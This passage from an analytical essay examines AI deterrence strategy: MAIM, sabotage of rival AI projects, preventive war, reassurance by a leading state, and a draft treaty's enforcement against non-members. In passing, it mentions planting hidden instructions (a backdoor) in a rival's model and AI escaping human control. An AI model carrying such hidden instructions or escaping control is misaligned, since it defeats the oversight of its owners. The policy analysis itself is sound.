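Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND. They argue that a government loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

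This makes the strategy demanding. Suppose a successful project would be worth 50 times its cost, and sabotage would destroy the project but do no other harm. A government that compared only average gains and losses would go ahead unless it thought sabotage was at least 98% likely to succeed. If success were worth only five times the cost, the threshold would be 80%. Cautious leaders might be deterred below these thresholds, as Abecassis allows, and so might leaders who feared losing control of the AI. But leaders who believed that coming second meant subjugation might go ahead even above them.

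Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A rival that kept racing would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and threats aimed at the most dangerous methods could push it towards safer ones. The supply chain for AI chips is also fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Delaney adds that a saboteur could plant hidden instructions in a model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the owner hesitate to trust the model with military work.

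These replies make it plausible that sabotage could delay a rival, which is less than the name of the strategy implies. A delay helps if somebody uses the time to negotiate, make AI safer or catch up. Otherwise the saboteur has to keep attacking a rival that learns from each attack. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

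### Whether the threat is credible, and what might follow

China would take a great risk by attacking American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore a Chinese threat to attack. Delaney also points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

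Governments also regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials grasp what is at stake. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. Iran has already treated data centres as military targets, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But the fighting had already begun, so those strikes are weak evidence of whether China would attack American soil in peacetime.

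A government could make its threats more believable by starting small. It might begin with cyberattacks, then damage power connections, and consider missiles only if everything else failed. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Abecassis warns that if disrupting a project only delays it, the attacker has to threaten wider harm to deter a determined rival. The strategy then shifts from making a project fail to punishing the country behind it, which is more likely to lead to war.

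Rehman and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence might lead a state to misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but they blame the race itself. They argue that rival states would fear each other's projects even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and that Russia, which has little AI of its own, might prefer outright war to being left behind. They believe clear warnings and inspections would make a dangerous situation safer. This is a reasonable defence of the paper's advice, though it means accepting that a state can't count on sabotage remaining limited.

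Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, using the case in which the United States leads and China responds:

| Claim | His probability, if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

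Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That could lead to war, or to American companies carrying on in hidden or fortified data centres. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. But if they are right, sabotage would fail dangerously about two times in five when China attacks effectively.

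### Whether MAIM contradicts the assumption about governments

Deterrence depends on governments responding very well to AI risk, which is a problem for people who turn to it because they think governments don't respond. Under MAIM, officials must follow a rival's research, judge correctly when it becomes dangerous, prepare the means to stop it, and risk a war based on that judgement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that governments are slow and may not develop ways to sabotage AI in time. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be sure enough of the danger to act.

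Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the people who would sabotage a rival's AI projects need little persuading. Spies collect secrets and military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' computers even in peacetime. A president can order sabotage without a new law, whereas regulating a country's own companies usually requires legislation and makes powerful enemies at home. A government may therefore be able to sabotage AI projects abroad even if it can't regulate AI at home. Their argument is convincing about preparing for an attack, but less so about deciding to attack a nuclear power, which would be up to political leaders.

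A government can also fear a rival's dominance without fearing that AI will escape control. It would then see no reason to slow its own companies for safety's sake, yet have a strong reason to stop a foreign project that was far ahead. This combination is coherent and probably common, so MAIM does not simply contradict the assumption about governments. But what a government fears affects which projects it would stop:

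| What the government fears | Would it sabotage a rival far ahead? | Would it sabotage a rival that is level? | Would it slow its own project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither danger | No | No | No |
| A rival's dominance only | Yes, if it dares | Probably not | Only under threat |
| Loss of control only | Yes, if it dares | Yes, if it dares | Probably, if others do |
| Both | Yes, if it dares | Yes, if it dares | Probably, if others do |

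If two evenly matched governments feared only each other's dominance, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other's AI projects. They could keep racing until one of them lost control of its AI, in which case MAIM would preserve the balance of power without preventing the catastrophe. A government will object to a dangerous project that gives nobody a lead only if it also fears loss of control.

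To fear dominance, a government must also believe that superintelligence is possible. Chinese experts who expect human-level AI in 20 years, and American officials who call it a distraction, would see no reason for sabotage. Evidence that changed their minds might not make them more cautious. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that the best outcomes involve an American government that is very alert to AI, but that a government almost as alert could produce the worst outcomes. Such a government might understand that AI brings power but not that AI could escape control.

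A state that sabotages its rival while racing ahead would probably provoke retaliation, so Delaney thinks the United States would give way more readily if China also limited its own projects. Limits on both sides would amount to a joint slowdown, whether or not the two countries called it an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome that outcome. They see deterrence as a path to cooperation, since suspicious governments won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Their strategy therefore doesn't support the claim that negotiation is pointless.

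### Preventive attack

A state might also go to war to keep a rival from gaining AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine when that would be likely. They assume that AGI would change the balance of power and consider three ways this could lead to war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

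The second finding may seem surprising, because most writers on MAIM worry about the country that is behind. A country that already has AGI knows that it works and may hope its new weapons would let it attack with few losses, while the country behind has to risk war over something it has never seen. If Burdette and Demelash are right, Aschenbrenner's strategy has another danger, because a government that won the race and believed its safety depended on staying ahead might be tempted to attack a runner-up that was catching up.

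The record of nuclear weapons supports the judgement that such attacks are rare, at least between great powers. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites and asked whether the Soviet Union would help. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The states that suffered preventive attacks on nuclear sites, including Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China now has hundreds.

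This history might be a poor guide if leaders came to believe that superintelligence would neutralize their nuclear deterrent. A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have less to gain by waiting, whether or not it was right. A leading state may therefore want to reassure its rivals even if it has no plan to dominate them.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

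*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. This "restraint" is a promise about how to use AI, and would not require the United States to slow development. Patell and Guest present it as a way to protect Americans from a preventive war, and compare it to Cold War decisions to arrange American nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

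Such a promise is hard to believe because an aggressive government could make it too, then break it once it had overwhelming power. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election before it had to keep the promise.

The earlier example of Arden and Boral illustrates the first problem. A sincere Arden would sacrifice up to 4.4 to be believed, and an insincere one no more than 3. But suppose that winning the race alone brings dominance, which raises its value from 5 to 8. An insincere Arden would then gain 6 by deceiving Boral, so it would make any sacrifice that a sincere one would, and no such sacrifice could prove that Arden is sincere.

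Public promises are also weak, because voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Patell and Guest therefore suggest measures that would make domination difficult even for a government that wanted it: writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI should behave, building limits into hardware, and changing who may use the most powerful systems and how. Delaney adds that an AI with such instructions would also have to block attempts to build a successor without them. The United States might not want to bind itself so tightly, and China would need a way to check that the AI in use followed the published rules.

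Reassurance becomes easier when the rival is unsure of the danger. Suppose Boral thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50% chance that Arden will get such an AI if it is possible, and a 40% chance that Arden would then use it against Boral. Boral therefore puts its overall risk at 10%. If Boral would attack only at a risk above 8%, Arden can prevent a war by persuading Boral that the chance of Arden using the AI against it is 20%, which lowers the overall risk to 5%. If Boral were certain that dominance was possible and that Arden would get the AI, the same reassurance would lower the risk only from 40% to 20%, and Boral would still attack.

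Patell and Guest use this kind of uncertainty to answer Hendrycks and Khoja, who say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. A country may not need complete trust to hold back from a terrible war. It might also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, in which case the leader would have to keep its promise only until the others catch up.

A government's promise would also have to cover its companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Beijing would probably see a superintelligence at OpenAI or Anthropic the same way, whatever the company's legal relationship with Washington.

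Other researchers at RAND would rather make an AI lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand disruption, so that the country would not have to win the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Missile submarines had a similar effect during the Cold War, because a country that could retaliate after any attack had less reason to strike first. Resilience is attractive if a rival really is unwilling to agree, because a government could pursue it without the rival's consent. But it would do little to stop either side from building an AI that neither could control.

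### Forcing states outside an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree on limits but another country refuses to join. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that members of such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* turns this idea into detailed rules.

As a first step, the draft would have members normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to any country outside the treaty. Members would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with technology that the industry reached around 2011 or later. That includes the processors in phones and many other ordinary products, so a country that stayed out could suffer serious economic harm. A country that joined could buy chips again, under supervision.

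If a country nevertheless tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, or at once in an emergency, any member could sabotage the project, seize chips or use military force against it. The member would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

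These limits on attacks are weaker than they look. A member could attack on its own judgement, and the treaty's council would review the attack only afterwards. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Those training limits are low enough that a country could become a target for training a model smaller than the one DeepSeek released in January 2025.

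The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments have not accepted that it covers a danger that may be years away. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Members of the AI treaty would promise not to treat an attack under its rules as aggression. That promise wouldn't bind countries that never signed the treaty, so the target and its allies could still respond with force.

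The draft AI treaty's notes mention the weak point in the nuclear precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four built nuclear weapons. Other governments eventually tolerated this. The AI treaty's drafters don't think the world could tolerate even one uncontrolled superintelligence, so their treaty would need enforcement that never failed.

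Coercion would work best against countries that depend on imported chips and can't fight back. Russia has nuclear weapons but can't make advanced chips, so members could probably rely on cutting off its supplies. If China or the United States stayed out, members would face the same problems as under MAIM, including the risk of nuclear war. Cutting off supplies would also work less well if better algorithms allowed a small country to build dangerous AI with chips it already had. Members would then have to use force more often or accept a danger they had formed the alliance to prevent.
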